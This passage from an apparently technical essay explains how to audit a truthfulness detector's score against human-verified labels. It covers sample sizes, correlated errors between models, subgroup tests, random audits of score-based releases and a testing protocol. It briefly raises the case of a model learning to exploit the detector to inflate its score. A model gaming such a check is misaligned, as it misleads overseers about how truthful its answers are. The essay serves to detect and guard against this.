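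Using a model from another company does not reliably solve this. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, using probes on the models' activations to read their verdicts. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for models of the same family to 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. That share depends on how often each model errs as well as on how closely their errors match. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between two quite different kinds of automated judge.

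An auditor can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood. Their shared error rate is at least as high as the rate at which this happens. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low rate is not evidence that the labels are sound. People also make mistakes, as the earlier audits of human labels showed, but at least some labels should come from people who consult evidence that the detector doesn't use.

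### How many claims to verify

The number of labels needed for a transport test depends on the size of the gap and on how much Y − f(S) varies from claim to claim. For the new version in the running example, it takes four values:

| Verdict and truth | Share of claims | Y − f(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and true | 72.75% | 0.053 |
| Accepted and false | 12.5% | −0.947 |
| Flagged and true | 2.25% | 0.667 |
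| Flagged and false | 12.5% | −0.333 |

The average is −0.107 and the variance is 0.127. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the standard formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.127 / 0.107² ≈ 87

About 90 independently sampled claims would usually be enough to show that the old conversion fails. At $7.50 per claim, they would cost about $675.

This calculation assumes the old conversion is known exactly. If the developer had estimated it from 500 verified claims from the old version, the test would need about 96 claims from the new version. If the developer had used only 100, the test would need about 160.

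Detecting a smaller gap requires many more labels. With the same variance, the test would need about 400 labeled claims to detect a 5-point gap and 2,500 to detect a 2-point gap. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per system. In the running example, the test would detect the failure 56% of the time with 50 labels and 99% with 200. But with 200 labels it would detect a 3-point gap only about 22% of the time, so the developer should again set an equivalence margin instead of treating an insignificant result as a pass. With 90 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the average of Y − f(S) extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate.

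Showing that the conversion failed is also easier than showing that the new version is less truthful, because the conversion is wrong by 10.7 points while truthfulness fell by only 5. To detect that fall by comparing labels alone, the developer would need about 1,090 verified claims from each version. About 680 from each would be enough if the detector also scored a large number of other claims from both versions and the developer corrected each version's score with that version's labels. The detector therefore reduces the number of labels needed by more than a third, even though its uncorrected score wrongly indicates that truthfulness rose.

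All these numbers assume that the claims are independent, but claims in the same answer often share errors. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of a biography may be wrong. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (k − 1) × r

where k is the number of claims checked per answer and r is the correlation between errors in the same answer. If people check 10 claims per answer and r is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 87 claims become about 166. With an r of 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the number is about 320. Checking one random claim from each of 90 answers avoids the problem, although reading more answers may cost more per claim. Longer answers contain more claims, so answers should then be sampled in proportion to their number of claims, or the results weighted to match.

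If a developer checks the results of an ordinary test repeatedly as labels come in, and stops once the gap is significant, the rate of false alarms rises above 5%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid however often the developer checks. The method also sends more outputs for human checking where the human label is harder to predict. Every output keeps some chance of selection, and each label is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so the label for an output with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times.

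This method's intervals stay valid even if the automated judges are biased and share errors, provided the human labels are right. On Chatbot Arena data, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within 5 points, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. Gao and colleagues assume that the outputs come from a fixed population, so their guarantee doesn't cover a model or mix of users that changes during the audit.

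### What a zero average can hide

A conversion can be right on average but wrong for every kind of question. Suppose it overstates truthfulness by 20 points on obscure topics, which make up 20% of claims, and understates it by 5 points on the rest. The average gap is 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 5, or zero, so the transport test would usually pass. If obscure topics later make up 60% of claims, the same conversion will overstate truthfulness by 10 points. For users who ask only about obscure topics, it overstates truthfulness by 20 points from the start.

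Landesberg and Narayan suggest running the test separately for important groups of users or questions, and for each of ten bands of the detector's score. Testing by band can reveal, for example, that claims with the best scores are less reliable than before while those with the worst scores are more reliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly extends its correction to cases where a judge's error rates differ between parts of the evaluation set.

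Each group needs enough labels of its own. A random sample of 90 claims would contain only about 18 on obscure topics, so the developer may need to sample small groups more heavily and weight the results in the overall average. Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% even if the conversion is right for every group. Testing each group at the 0.5% level lowers that chance to about 5% but requires about 70% more labels per group. It is best to choose a few groups in advance, based on where errors would do the most harm and where the intervention is most likely to have changed the answers.

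The same labels also show how the detector's error rates changed, but much less precisely. Of 90 claims from the new version, about 22 would be false, so the margin of error for the detector's specificity would be about 21 points. A small sample can therefore show that the conversion has failed, but it may not show why.

### How relying on the score removes the evidence

Suppose many tests go well, and the developer starts using Schultzberg's rule to ship or reject new versions on their scores alone. People then verify only the versions the rule leaves undecided. The record keeps growing, but the new entries don't include any decisions made on scores alone, which are the ones the developer most needs to check.

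If the relation between score and truth breaks down only for large improvements, the verified versions will look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that any rate of bad releases, from 0% to 100%, is compatible with the same data from the versions in between. This is a serious problem for detectors because a model that learns to exploit one may improve its score by an unusually large amount.

The remedy is to verify a random sample of the versions that would otherwise skip verification. Because the sample is random, the results are representative of all such versions. The developer can release the sampled versions before verification is finished, much as accelerated approval lets a drug reach patients before a trial confirms its benefit.

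Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes each period and releases about 19 of them based on the score alone. The release rule is supposed to keep the share of releases that bring no benefit below 10%. From the seventh period on, changes that raise the true score by more than 2 points do worse on the real outcome, as they might if developers had begun to exploit the measure. The share of releases with no benefit then rises to 31%, or about six per period.

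The company caught the breakdown in 1.7% of simulations when it monitored only the changes it still tested. When it also audited a random 40% of its releases, it caught the breakdown in 96% of simulations, typically three or four periods after the breakdown began. The average number of harmful releases after the breakdown fell from 59 to 23 per simulation.

An audit rate of 40% is high, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate open. A lower rate would cost less but take longer to reveal a problem. The simulation also covered only one kind of breakdown, and its outcome was user behaviour, which takes an experiment to measure. Truthfulness is easier to audit, since the developer can save the answers and have people check them later.

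### A testing protocol

A developer who wants to use a detector score as evidence of truthfulness could proceed in this order:

1. **Fix the outcome and the class of changes.** Before seeing any scores, the developer writes down the main outcome, the limits on refusals and lost detail, the class of change, and the largest error in the conversion they will tolerate.

2. **Sample both arms.** Both versions answer the same randomly chosen prompts, and people verify a random sample of claims from each without knowing which version wrote them or what the detector's verdict was. The sample must include claims that the detector accepted. In the running example, half of the new version's false claims are among them, and a team that checked only flagged claims would never find those. The prompts must not be ones the developer used to train the model or tune the detector.

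3. **Test the conversion.** The developer fits f on the old version's labels and calculates the average of Y − f(S) on the new version's, with an interval that allows for claims from the same answer. They repeat this for the groups chosen in advance. If the interval extends beyond the margin on the negative side, they stop using the old conversion and report the corrected estimate, with its own interval.

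4. **Set a limit for reliance.** Suppose the interval for the average of Y − f(S) runs from −4 to 2 points. The score could then overstate truthfulness by as much as 4 points, so a predicted gain of 3 points is not good evidence of improvement, and one of 8 points is better evidence. The limit should also state which class of changes it covers and the range of scores in the verified data. Landesberg and Narayan treat a conversion as unsafe for absolute estimates if more than 5% of the new system's scores fall outside that range. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) would let automated ratings replace human judgment only where the stakes are low and the thing to be measured is well defined.

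5. **Audit again after each change.** A new training method, a new source of documents or a different mix of questions can all break the conversion. Within a class that has passed repeatedly, the developer can move to random audits, but each round of training against the detector needs its own sample. Changes to the detector count too, including small ones. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples in a judge's prompt. With more "yes" examples, measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points, although not a single answer had changed.
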